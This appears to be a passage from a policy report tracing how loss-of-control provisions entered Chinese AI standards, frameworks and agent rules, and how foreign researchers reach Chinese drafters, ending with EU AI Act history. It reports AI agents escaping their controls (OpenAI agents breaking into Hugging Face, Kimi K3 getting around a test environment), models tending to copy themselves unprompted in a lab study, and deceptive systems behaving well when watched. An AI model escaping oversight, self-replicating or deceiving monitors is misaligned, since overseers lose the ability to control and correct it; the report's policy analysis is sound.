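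Foreign experts can also attend some TC260 events through their work on international committees. More than 30 such experts, from countries including Germany, the United States and Britain, joined over 900 Chinese participants at a forum in Kunming in September 2025, according to SESEC. Chinese members of foreign bodies also pass on ideas from abroad. Li Tieyan of Huawei, who is vice chair of an AI security group at ETSI, a European standards organisation, spoke about trends in international standards at the Zhuhai plenary.

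SESEC's agendas list the standards each group discussed, but not who proposed the wording. A foreign-owned member may have changed a clause in a Chinese AI standard, but no public record shows that one did.

### Notice through the World Trade Organization

Mandatory standards can open another channel, through the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that plans a compulsory product requirement must notify other members if the requirement may significantly affect trade and either departs from the relevant international standard or covers something for which none exists.

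A government must send the notice while it can still amend the text. Other governments may then comment in writing, and the drafting government must discuss those comments on request and take them into account. The agreement requires only a "reasonable time" for comments, but the responsible WTO committee recommends at least 60 days. In an urgent matter of safety, health or national security, a government may adopt the rule first and send the notice afterwards.

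Only governments can comment in this way. A researcher has to send the argument to the trade officials at home who handle these notices, and they decide whether to pass it on. They will ask whether a rule restricts trade more than it needs to, which is unlikely to help a researcher who wants a stricter rule. An argument for adopting an existing international test would suit them better. Researchers can also use the notices as an alert, because governments must submit them in English, French or Spanish and the WTO publishes them.

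China's standard on labelling AI-generated content shows how uncertain this channel is for AI. SESEC's 2024 report called it the country's first mandatory AI standard and expected it to affect every generative AI service operating in China. Even if that is a significant effect on trade, China could argue that a standard for online services falls outside the agreement, which covers goods. SESEC's report doesn't mention a notification, but China may have sent one, and a search of the WTO's public database could settle this. The labelling standard therefore doesn't show that a trade comment has ever changed a Chinese AI text. The planned mandatory standard on AI agents may be a better test, especially if it covers agents built into phones or other devices.

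### Concordia AI and joint research

Chinese agencies commission reports from research institutes. Qiao-Franco and van Beek also describe a process called *pishi*, through which prominent people can send recommendations directly to the ministries drafting regulations. A foreigner would normally need a Chinese colleague to use either route. Many of the institutes that advise the government also work with foreigners. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, for example, helped launch a 58-member committee on AI security governance under the CAC.

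Concordia AI is the most visible intermediary between these institutes and foreign researchers. It publishes its English-language newsletter and organises an annual forum on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which brings foreign experts together with Chinese officials and companies. One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, helped to write the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment led by the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). Concordia AI can therefore explain foreign ideas to Chinese institutes in their own terms and tell foreigners which institute to approach.

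In July 2025 Concordia AI published a risk framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes it as a guide for developers on managing severe risks from general-purpose models. The framework sets early warning signs and "red lines", limits that a model should not cross, for dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication and deception. A companion report gives the results of testing 18 leading models against them. The framework resembles the frontier safety policies of Western developers, and Zhou Bowen, whose laboratory published it, now chairs WG9. Although the framework is voluntary, its ideas could therefore easily enter a national standard.

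Concordia AI's account of its own role is naturally favourable. Its co-authorship of the framework is on the public record, but a foreign funder or researcher would need other evidence to conclude that it changed a rule. Foreigners also can't count on it to represent them, since it has its own views and has to keep the trust of Chinese institutions.

The clearest example of a Chinese text following a foreign one involves CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds at which they would act to reduce a risk. Only one Chinese company, Zhipu, signed at the time. CAICT was already in contact with people who followed the subject through Concordia AI, which it had joined that March in collecting examples of good practice in frontier AI safety. In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry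 Alliance, which CAICT helps to run, released its own safety commitments, with 17 signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Singer and colleagues treat these as a domestic version of the Seoul pledge.

The dates and the form of the pledge support that reading. CAICT turned a foreign idea into a Chinese text within seven months, but dropped or softened much of the content. Its commitments, as Concordia AI lists them, cover safety teams, testing, data security, infrastructure and transparency, but omit thresholds for action, the most demanding part of the original idea. A revision in July 2025 added a commitment to international dialogue and a promise to prevent risks in "frontier fields", without defining those risks. It also removed specific references to AI agents and robots. Five more companies signed.

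CAICT's later work also shows that a statement at an international event may reveal little about an institution's priorities. In July 2025 its head, Yu Xiaohui, warned a Shanghai audience that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. CAICT's 58-page report on AI safety that November did not discuss those dangers, according to *AI Safety in China #24* (2025). In the report, CAICT rated loss of control a "medium-low" priority because the harm would be very severe but was unlikely soon.

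Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) is closer to the top of government. Its head, Xue Lan, advises the State Council, and the institute makes recommendations on Chinese AI policy. Foreigners can work with it on research and events. In July 2025 it held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination with Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, another Tsinghua centre and two Oxford groups. The organisers used the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not say who said it. This lets officials and advisers speak more freely, but it makes any influence on a later text very hard to trace.

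### China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) gives foreigners a single place to contact several of these experts. It launched in February 2025, on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris, as China's counterpart to the safety institutes in Britain, the United States and other countries. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Its founders include Xue, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

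Foreigners gave Chinese experts a model and a reason to push for China's AI safety institute, and the experts did the political work at home. Singer and colleagues trace the institute's origins through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports, starting with concern among a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, before there were foreign institutes to copy. The British government then invited China to its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced their own institutes. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute in response to remarks by Max Tegmark, a researcher based in the United States. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai were soon competing for the role.

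CnAISDA has a narrow mandate to represent China in discussions abroad and advise the government. Unlike the British institute, it does not appear to test models. In mid-2025 it had no visible staff or budget of its own, while the British institute had started with £50 million a year. CnAISDA's website was only in English. Huo Fupeng, an official at the state planning agency, confirmed in July 2025 that CnAISDA's founders had government support, but a different agency, the CAC, leads most of the drafting. Americans face a further complication because the US government has put the Beijing Academy, one of CnAISDA's member bodies, on an export blacklist.

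Singer and colleagues suggest that the people behind CnAISDA may be influencing China's leaders. They point to the official summary of an April 2025 Politburo study session, which warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI and called for systems to monitor risks and respond to emergencies. But Zheng Nanning, the academic who briefed the Politburo, had not previously spoken in public about the safety of the most advanced AI, so the leaders may have come to the subject some other way. Singer and colleagues also found that, by June 2025, CnAISDA had not turned its international work into substantial safety policy at home.

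### Scientists' dialogues and private meetings

Some of the same Chinese experts meet foreign scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that began in 2023. Participants, who need standing in the field to get in, agree on a joint statement. The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai in July 2025. Bengio, Yao, Xue and Fu signed the statement, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. They warned that future systems might deceive people and escape human control, and asked governments and companies to commit to red lines that others could verify.

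The dialogues work at the agenda stage. They are useful partly because their Chinese signatories can take agreed wording to the officials they advise. CnAISDA's launch document, for instance, had already called for scientific agreement on "risks and red lines" and for warning thresholds for systems that could threaten human survival. Yao, Xue and Fu were involved in both CnAISDA and the dialogues, so ideas probably passed between the two, but those ideas may have come from Yao and his colleagues rather than from foreigners.

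Warnings of this kind have reached Chinese legal scholarship. Zhou Hui, who led one group of scholars in drafting a model AI law, published an essay in 2025 that cited leading AI scientists on the danger of systems more capable than people. He proposed that the State Council should have the power to suspend the development or use of especially dangerous AI. If a statute ever included that power, researchers could trace it partly to the scientists' warnings. So far the power is only one scholar's proposal, and he acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

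Hinton's meetings in summer 2025 show how much access a famous scientist can get. Before the World AI Conference he met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, together with Yao and two former American technology executives. During the conference he met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. Hinton told Long that AI "must remain under human control", according to the official summary that Concordia AI quotes. Neither summary specifies which risks the men discussed.

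At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang said that people should always control AI. This is weak evidence of Hinton's influence, because Li had given much the same speech a year earlier and a science ministry committee led by Xue had published the same principle in 2021. Neither of the two officials Hinton met runs the CAC or TC260. His visit may have given the subject more prestige among officials, which could help Chinese experts who already wanted stricter rules, but there is no sign of this in any regulatory text.

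Less famous researchers can reach officials at conferences. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes a six-day trip the three made to Shanghai and Beijing that April, shortly before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. All three worked for American policy organisations. They gave talks on loss of control at two forums and spoke privately with researchers, company representatives and officials. Kelly presented a method, adapted from intelligence work, for spotting early signs that people were losing control of a system, and Elmgren spoke about ways to monitor AI. They left believing that the United States and China had a basis for structured dialogue.

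Many policy institutes could make a similar trip if a Chinese host invited them. Kelly and colleagues claim only that they tested ideas and built relationships. AI was already on the summit's agenda, so its inclusion doesn't show that the trip succeeded. They also wrote that they had gone to make "the American case", although they did not represent their government. A Chinese official drafting a domestic rule might reasonably discount advice presented that way.

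### A report for a conference run by the regulator

Foreigners can take a more formal role close to the CAC through the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. In November 2024 the CAC set up a specialised committee on AI there, with members from Chinese companies, foreign academics, and executives from IBM, SAP and Cisco. A year later the committee's safety programme published a report led jointly by Zeng Yi and the University of Cambridge's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. About 40 experts from China and elsewhere contributed.

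Ó hÉigeartaigh and the other foreign contributors could put their views into this text directly. The report discusses the risks of losing control of AI and of AI helping people with weapons of mass destruction. It proposes a system centred on the United Nations, with shared safety tests, cross-border warnings, and emergency procedures for stopping dangerous experiments or withdrawing a model. The proposals are addressed to governments in general and have no force in Chinese law.

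*AI Safety in China #24* said the report could shape the CAC's views because the regulator has close ties to the conference. It also noted that the official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention its safety. Stronger evidence of influence would be a later CAC draft that adopted one of the report's more specific ideas, such as its emergency procedures, before Chinese experts had proposed the same thing elsewhere.

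The table compares the channels and gives rough estimates of their costs to a foreign researcher. The last column covers changes to Chinese texts, regardless of how senior the people reached were.

| Channel | Who has access | Stage | Cost | Evidence of a changed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written comment | Anyone | Comment draft | Low: translation and a few days' work | Weak: drafts change, but no AI clause traced to a foreign comment |
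| Business group | Member companies | Drafting and comment draft | Medium: fees and a shared position | Weak: pressure won seats, with no AI clause traced to it |
| TC260 working group | Organisations established in China, including foreign-owned ones | Drafting of standards | High: a Chinese entity and expert staff | Weak: no AI clause traced to a foreign-owned member |
| WTO comment | Governments, which may pass on a researcher's argument | Comment draft of a mandatory standard | Low to write, but needs official support | None for AI |
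| Work with Concordia AI, CAICT, Tsinghua or the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Researchers with a willing Chinese partner | Agenda and drafting | Medium: months of joint work | Moderate for voluntary texts, none for binding rules |
| CnAISDA | Foreign safety institutes and invited experts | Agenda | Medium: regular contact | None for domestic rules, though foreign models influenced its creation |
| IDAIS | Invited senior scientists and policy experts | Agenda | High: an established reputation | Weak: similar wording in Chinese experts' proposals |
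| Private meetings with senior officials | A few famous people | Agenda | High: fame and a well-connected host | None |
| Conference visits | Researchers with an invitation | Agenda | Medium: travel and preparation | None |
| World Internet Conference committee | Selected academics and companies | Agenda | Medium: months of joint work | Strong for the committee's own report, none for Chinese rules |

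## How loss-of-control provisions entered Chinese standards and policy

In February 2024 TC260, the committee that writes most of China's AI safety standards, published a document telling companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself. Less than three months later, a draft national standard based on that document omitted the warning. A voluntary framework brought back the topic of loss of control that September. The topic has since appeared in a government policy on AI agents, and drafters are now working on a mandatory standard that covers some of the same issues.

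Chinese officials have used the phrase "loss of control" in two senses. In the framework, it refers to a future system that gathers resources, copies itself and competes with people for power. In the agent policy, it seems closer to faults that companies already see, such as an agent using a tool without permission. Laboratories can already test for such faults, which may be why only this second sense is on its way into a compulsory text.

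| Date | Text | Legal force | Wording on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | TC260-003, comment draft | Technical document used in filing | None |
| February 2024 | TC260-003, final | Technical document used in filing | Caution toward AI that may deceive people, self-replicate or self-modify |
| May 2024 | National standard on generative AI, comment draft | Recommended once issued | None |
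| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | Voluntary | Future AI might compete with people for control |
| April 2025 | GB/T 45654-2025, final national standard | Recommended | None |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Voluntary | New principle of "preventing loss of control" |
| October 2025 | Cybersecurity Law, new Article 20 | Statute | None, but the state is to improve risk monitoring |
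| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | Policy of three agencies | "Operational loss of control" named as a risk |
| July 2026 | Standard on agent applications, project approved | Mandatory once issued | No text yet; planners cite uncontrolled permissions and deviation from intent |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Voluntary | More attention to agents and robots |

### From TC260-003 to a national standard

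The generative AI measures of July 2023 called for a security assessment, and TC260 set out the details in TC260-003. It published the comment draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), on 11 October. The draft was mostly about content. For instance, companies had to blacklist a source of training data if more than 5 per cent of it was illegal or "unhealthy". The general provisions were two paragraphs on filing and the other laws a company had to follow.

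The final text, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), adds a sentence in the same place requiring companies to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that may be able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify". Companies must also consider the risk that people will use generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

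TC260-003 was a technical document, which ranks below a national standard, but companies could not easily ignore it. It set the criteria for the assessment under the generative AI measures, as SESEC notes, and a company had to submit its assessment report when it filed with the regulator.

The sentence on long-term risks had no obvious test, though. In the October draft, companies had to assess themselves item by item against every requirement. The final text instead referred them to a chapter whose sections cover training data, generated content and refusals to answer. A developer could probably comply with the sentence by stating that it had considered the risks.

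No published account identifies who proposed the sentence. The final text lists 35 drafting organisations, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which both work with foreign safety researchers. Britain's summit at Bletchley Park, to which China was invited, also took place between the draft and the final text. So foreign influence is possible. But a small group of Chinese scientists had worried about advanced AI since the late 2010s, and one of them could have suggested the sentence without prompting from abroad.

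The draft national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2024), appeared on 17 May 2024. It replaced the general provisions with an overview of the problems that AI services "currently face", such as cybersecurity, data security and personal information. It omitted the sentence on long-term risks, including the part about weapons.

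Anyone who noticed the removal had 66 days to ask the drafters to reverse it. Geopolitechs (2024), in *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?*, described the draft in English within a week and gave the deadline for comments as 22 July. CSET's full English translation is dated 5 December, more than four months after the deadline, so a researcher who relied on it would have learned what the drafters had removed too late to comment.

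The two agencies issued the final version, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), as GB/T 45654 on 25 April 2025, and it took effect that November. After the comment period, the drafters added a duty to inspect models regularly for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behavior) and removed a duty to assess the chip supply chain. They did not restore the sentence on long-term risks to the requirements or add those risks to the standard's list of 31 safety risks, which ranges from inciting subversion to giving unhelpful answers in a medical service.

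The standard's tests would not suit loss of control anyway. Companies build a bank of at least 2,000 questions and check a sample of the model's answers, at least 90 per cent of which must be free of the 31 risks. This may work for offensive content, but testers can't detect self-copying by reading answers, because a model copies itself through a series of actions. A 90 per cent pass rate would also be far too low for instructions on making a nerve agent.

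The drafters may have dropped the sentence because nobody could check whether a company had complied with it, or because they wanted to limit the standard to current problems. Some of the same organisations and people drafted both texts, so a complete change of personnel doesn't explain the removal. Both texts list Tsinghua and Zhongguancun Laboratory, a state laboratory in Beijing, as drafting organisations. Both also name Yao Xiangzhen as the first drafter and include the legal scholar Zhang Linghan.

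The omission probably affected later work too. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a research centre under the industry ministry was recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark. It would cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as GB/T 45654, which the centre had helped draft. The benchmark has six main dimensions, including value alignment (whether a model acts on human values), but none is specifically about loss of control. An outside expert might have suggested one, but would have had little time to apply, because the centre published its notice on a Monday in July and wanted applications by Tuesday.

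### Three versions of a voluntary framework

TC260 published the first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, four months after the draft standard omitted the long-term risks. The Straits Times describes it as the first Chinese AI safety framework with an explicit scenario of future loss of control. The drafters said they could not rule out that AI might one day obtain outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek power, and then compete with people for control.

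The framework went further than TC260-003, which named some worrying abilities but not their possible consequences. However, it carried less legal weight, because companies did not have to use it when they filed a model. It is unclear whether the people who wrote the earlier sentence were involved in the framework.

The drafters had a domestic reason to treat AI safety as politically important. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a major meeting of the party's Central Committee, linked AI safety to national security, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The drafters may still have taken the loss-of-control scenario from foreign research.

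The best evidence of a foreign link comes from commentaries that a government-supervised journal published after the framework came out. Experts from Zhongguancun Laboratory, which had helped to draft TC260-003, described catastrophic AI risks as "unknown unknowns" and quoted warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and the Venice meeting of the IDAIS scientists' dialogues. This shows that people close to the committee knew of these warnings and took them seriously. But the experts cited them to explain a finished text, which is weaker evidence than a citation in a drafting paper would be.

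In January 2025, TC260 published a draft plan of 24 current and future AI safety standards. The plan included work on loss of control, alignment and agent safety. One proposed standard, a guide to building "safety guardrails", was meant to address loss of control, though Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone had started writing it. A separate committee under the industry ministry published its own draft plan that March. The committee expected to finish standards on subjects such as interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs) within two to three years.

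The CAC released the second version of the framework in September 2025. It describes a possible scenario in which AI makes a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then acquires resources and seeks power. It also adds a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert interpretation on the CAC's website later explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, and mentioned the possibility of "AI breaking loose".

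The Carnegie Endowment traced another addition to version 2.0, on emotional dependence, to Chinese discussion of an American lawsuit. There is no comparable account of where the loss-of-control principle came from. The IDAIS statement from Shanghai and the risk framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory both addressed loss of control and appeared about two months earlier. Version 2.0 may draw on them, but it also extends a scenario already in version 1.0.

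Chinese laboratories were also producing evidence. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes an experiment at the Shanghai AI Laboratory on whether agents would copy themselves without being told to. In one scenario, demand on a system rose sharply and the agent could make a copy to help monitor the load. In the other, the agent's operating resources were cut. The researchers tracked four stages, from the agent recognising that something had to be done to checking that the copy had served its purpose. More than half of the 21 models they tested tended towards "uncontrolled self-replication". The paper came out at the end of September 2025, too late to explain why self-replication was in versions 1.0 and 2.0, but a drafter who wants to write a test for self-replication can now start from a Chinese method.

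Other TC260 work lagged behind the framework. On 22 September 2025 the committee released a practice guide on responding to AI emergencies. The guide divides incidents into harmful content, data security and cyberattacks, and grades each on four levels. Concordia AI found no mention of loss of control in it. If an agent copied itself to an outside server, the company running it would have to report the event under one of the existing categories or decide that none applied. The guide requires companies to tell regulators about significant incidents, so adding a category for loss of control could change what they report.

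President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". On 14 September the government released version 3.0 of the framework at the opening of a national cybersecurity week. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), said the new version paid closer attention to agents and to embodied AI, such as robots. The new version also called for better management of the safety of open-source models and software. Wen said agents could now carry out tasks by themselves, with effects in the physical world. The framework is still voluntary, but Wen expects that regulators may use it when overseeing AI products.

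Version 3.0 came out two months after escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and a month after Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a British test environment. The escapes may have affected the final wording. But Wen did not mention them, and Chinese agencies had been working on agent security since at least the spring.

### The 2026 policy on agents

That spring, the authorities were dealing with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks* reported that a national database had recorded 111 vulnerabilities linked to it in two weeks of April. Another state centre had found many counterfeit OpenClaw add-ons containing Trojan viruses. An executive at the cloud company Tuya Smart said it had given its entire workforce "digital employees" based on modified versions of the software.

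On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued joint guidelines on agents. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. Under the guidelines, developers are to get better at discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

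Xinhua presents the guidelines as a response to the growing number of vulnerabilities. OpenClaw is therefore the best-documented event behind any of the loss-of-control wording in these Chinese texts. It was a software security problem, and there was no suggestion that the agents were trying to escape. The OpenAI and Moonshot escapes can't have prompted the guidelines because they happened later, in July and August.

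The phrase is weak evidence of official support for work on systems that seek power, but the duties could still be useful. A company needs some of the same tools to stop a misconfigured agent as to stop one that is resisting its operators: logs, limits on permissions and a reliable way to shut the system down. However, a deceptive system might behave well whenever it was being watched, and better monitoring of ordinary faults would not necessarily solve that problem.

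### The mandatory standard on agents

The texts so far are voluntary or leave companies a good deal of room. A mandatory standard on agents would be stricter. The Standardization Law of 2017 and the market regulator's 2020 rules on mandatory standards set out the procedure:

1. A central government department proposes the standard.
2. The Standardization Administration reviews the proposal and normally invites public comment on it for at least 30 days.
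3. It approves the project and issues a plan with a number.
4. The responsible department organises the drafting.
5. The department publishes a comment draft, normally for at least 60 days, and China notifies the World Trade Organization if trade rules require it.
6. Experts examine the revised text.
7. The State Council, or a body it has authorised, approves and publishes the standard, which usually takes effect after a transition period.

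In July 2026 the agent standard completed the third step. The newspaper *People's Posts and Telecommunications News* reported in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026) that the Standardization Administration had issued the plan under number 20263116-Q-252, where Q marks a mandatory standard. The standard's title translates as "Basic Safety Requirements for Agent Applications". No comment draft appears to have come out by early December. The 2020 rules generally allow up to 24 months between issuing the plan and submitting a finished text, so the drafters could take until mid-2028, though they may well move faster.

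The CAC is in charge of the standard. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, is leading the drafting with the China Electronics Standardization Institute and CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre. All three are listed as drafters of TC260-003, which included a warning about self-replication, and of GB/T 45654, which didn't.

According to the newspaper, the danger now comes from AI systems' actions as well as their output, and includes information leaks, uncontrolled permissions, misuse of tools and deviation from intent. The newspaper says the standard should turn broad safety "red lines" into requirements that a laboratory can test, and give regulators a legal basis for supervision and for deciding which products may enter the market. Safety researchers could help most by working on the testable requirements, because "deviation from intent" means little until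 someone specifies a test. It could cover an agent that misunderstands a request to book a flight, or one that hides its actions from its user.

The standard is aimed at agents offered to the public, so it might not cover agents that a developer uses only internally. That would leave the same gap as the generative AI measures, which exempt unreleased models.

There is some evidence of an international contribution. China Mobile drew on earlier research in several standards organisations, including the standardisation arm of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. The list of risks also overlaps with foreign work on software security. In May, Xinhua had cited a report by the OWASP Foundation, an international body that catalogues software vulnerabilities. The report listed tool misuse and the hijacking of an agent's goals among the main threats. But these terms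 are common in the field, and the Chinese drafters could have learned them from many places.

The July attack on Hugging Face probably did not prompt the standard. The newspaper reported the approval on 28 July, only about two weeks later, and did not mention the attack. TC260's AI group had discussed a proposal for a basic security specification for agents around the beginning of April. That proposal may be a different project, but it shows that the committee was considering agent security well before the attack. The incidents could still influence the requirements, because the drafters have not yet published any.

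The newspaper also presents the standard as a way for China to gain more influence over international rules for agents. A foreign expert may therefore find a receptive audience for a test that other countries could share, but probably not for a request that China copy an American company's policy.

### Legislation

In October 2025 the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law for the first time since it took effect in 2017, and the changes have applied since January 2026. Under the new Article 20, the state will support AI research, improve ethics guidelines and strengthen the monitoring and assessment of risks. The article does not mention loss of control. It has the highest legal rank of the texts in the table but requires the least of companies. Concordia AI points out that it is in a chapter on what the state should promote and creates no new duties for developers.

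People drafting standards can still cite the article as a reason to write rules on risk assessment. There is no sign that the article came from foreign research. The party had already linked AI safety to national security in 2024. In February 2025, the government added AI to the risks that officials should monitor under the national emergency plan, alongside animal epidemics and unusual events in financial markets.

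China has moved slowly toward a comprehensive AI law. In March 2025 the legislature's Standing Committee promised only to "strengthen legislative research". Later that year a group of Chinese experts argued in the American journal *Science* for simplifying the existing rules, possibly through a single law. The group included Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, who led the two best-known drafts by scholars, and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek. They supported China's exemptions for research and open-source models but suggested "a more cautious approach" to the most advanced ones, because of the possible "extreme risks" of misuse.

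Zhang and someone named Wu Shaoqing are also listed as drafters of GB/T 45654, and DeepSeek is among the organisations that worked on it. So at least one person who wrote about extreme risks for an international scientific journal had also worked on a standard that left those risks out. A foreign researcher who replies to such an article in the same journal can be fairly confident that someone who drafts Chinese standards will read the reply.

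By July 2026 the language had become firmer. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) reported that China intended to accelerate AI legislation. A month later Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into a broader law.

On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a senior official at the state planning agency, gave the fullest public account yet of the government's plans. The Korean broadcaster SBS reported in *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화* (2026) that the agency was accelerating legislation to supervise AI from development to use, with rules extending from data to computing power. Wang also said that developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities.

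*Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới, reports that the Chinese government plans safety standards and ethical guidance for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Officials would review the rules regularly and amend provisions that no longer worked. Companies would get transition periods, and some industries would have regulatory sandboxes, in which firms can test products under supervision with more tolerance for mistakes. Wang also called on countries to share information about vulnerabilities and work together when risks arise.

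The life-cycle plan matters more for loss of control than the general promise of a law. Existing Chinese rules mostly apply when a company offers a service to the public, whereas rules on development could cover a model before its release. Mandatory incident disclosure would give researchers evidence they now get mainly from companies that choose to publish it. But Wang described a plan, and neither report gives a date for a bill or identifies the systems the standards would cover.

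News coverage tied the plan to loss of control more closely than Wang's reported remarks did. SBS cited a Bloomberg analysis that Beijing was responding to the possibility that AI might escape control or help with cyberattacks, while trying to strike a balance. SBS also mentioned the year's incidents and warnings from American technology executives. This interpretation is reasonable, and the September agreement between Trump and Xi to talk about AI incidents fits it. But it is still the journalists' own, and the agency had been mentioning safety in its plans since early 2025.

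### Texts still open in December 2026

The mandatory standard on agents offers the most room for safety content, because the drafters have settled the subject but have not published requirements. They could still require tests for self-replication, a reliable way to stop an agent, or reports when one evades its controls. They could also extend the standard to agents companies use internally, but that may need approval from people above the drafting group, since the project is limited to products for the public. Foreigners without an organisation in China can't join the drafting, so for now they would have to work through someone who can.

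Two related projects concern identifying and tracing agents. In June 2026 the market regulator announced seven national standards on connections between agents. The Hong Kong news service etnet (2026) reported in *智能體互聯國家標準發布* that the regulator planned to make the parts on identity codes mandatory in due course. Since the technical content already exists, an outsider would do better to suggest corrections than a new approach. The regulator also wants standards on auditing agents, and those are at an earlier stage. An audit standard could determine which records a company keeps, and so whether investigators can reconstruct what an escaped agent did.

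The industry ministry has sought comments on plans for another group of industry standards, which rank below national ones. They would cover AI safety governance, the classification of agent interfaces, and the security of the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools. *AI智能体标准立项，安全治理从模型走向接口协议* (DoNews, 2026) mentioned the plans in October, but the technology site reposted the article from a company-data service, which is not a strong source. The ministry's notice would show whether the projects had been approved and who was drafting them.

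TC260's planned guide to safety guardrails would be an obvious place for provisions on loss of control, if the committee is still working on it. The voluntary framework will probably change again. The authorities have published a new version every September, so proposals for a fourth version would be most useful in the first half of 2027. The AI law and the life-cycle standards are at an even earlier stage, and researchers can influence which systems they cover before debate over the wording begins.

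The newest opening is a proposed mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. On 2 December the industry ministry said it would seek public comment on the proposal, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). Each robot would need a tamper-proof identifier and would have to identify itself as a robot whenever it was switched on. The proposal would also bar robots from encouraging emotional dependence and let users turn off their emotional mode with one touch. The published summary does not mention an emergency stop for the whole machine. Because the ministry is asking for comments on the proposal itself, a researcher could suggest one before drafting begins.

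## How systemic-risk duties entered the EU AI Act and its code of practice

In 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead a group working out how companies should reduce severe risks from their most advanced AI models. The group's work became part of a code of practice for complying with the AI Act, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act. By contrast, nobody has shown that a foreigner wrote a clause of a Chinese AI rule.

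The first version of the AI Act contained no systemic-risk duties, and they had to be added before the Commission could ask anyone to specify them in detail.

### The proposal of 2021 and the Council's answer

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that much of the draft was adapted from EU product safety law. The draft sorted AI systems by their intended use, so a tool for screening job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter was not. General-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their own products, had no particular intended use, so they didn't fit any category and their developers had no duties.

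The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then amend an EU proposal. Each settles its own position, and the two negotiate a final text with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues. Outsiders can follow the first stage fairly well, but EU institutions do not publish a record of the trilogues.

In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, asked the Commission to make the Act cover general-purpose systems. That November Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, circulated the first official text to mention them. Under its wording, putting a general-purpose system on the market would not by itself bring the system under the Act, and responsibility would fall on whoever adapted it for a regulated use. The institute may have helped to get the subject onto the agenda, but this first clause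 suited developers of general-purpose systems.

France took over the Council chair in 2022 and proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems after all. According to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), the Council unanimously adopted its position that December. Under that position, general-purpose systems would have to meet the high-risk requirements only once the Commission had adopted a further act setting out how. A developer could also avoid the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions.

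The Council's text already covered general-purpose AI when national ambassadors approved it on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which is often credited with bringing the subject into the Act. ChatGPT did make the subject more important, and people who had worked on it in 2021 and 2022, when few politicians cared, had a year's head start.

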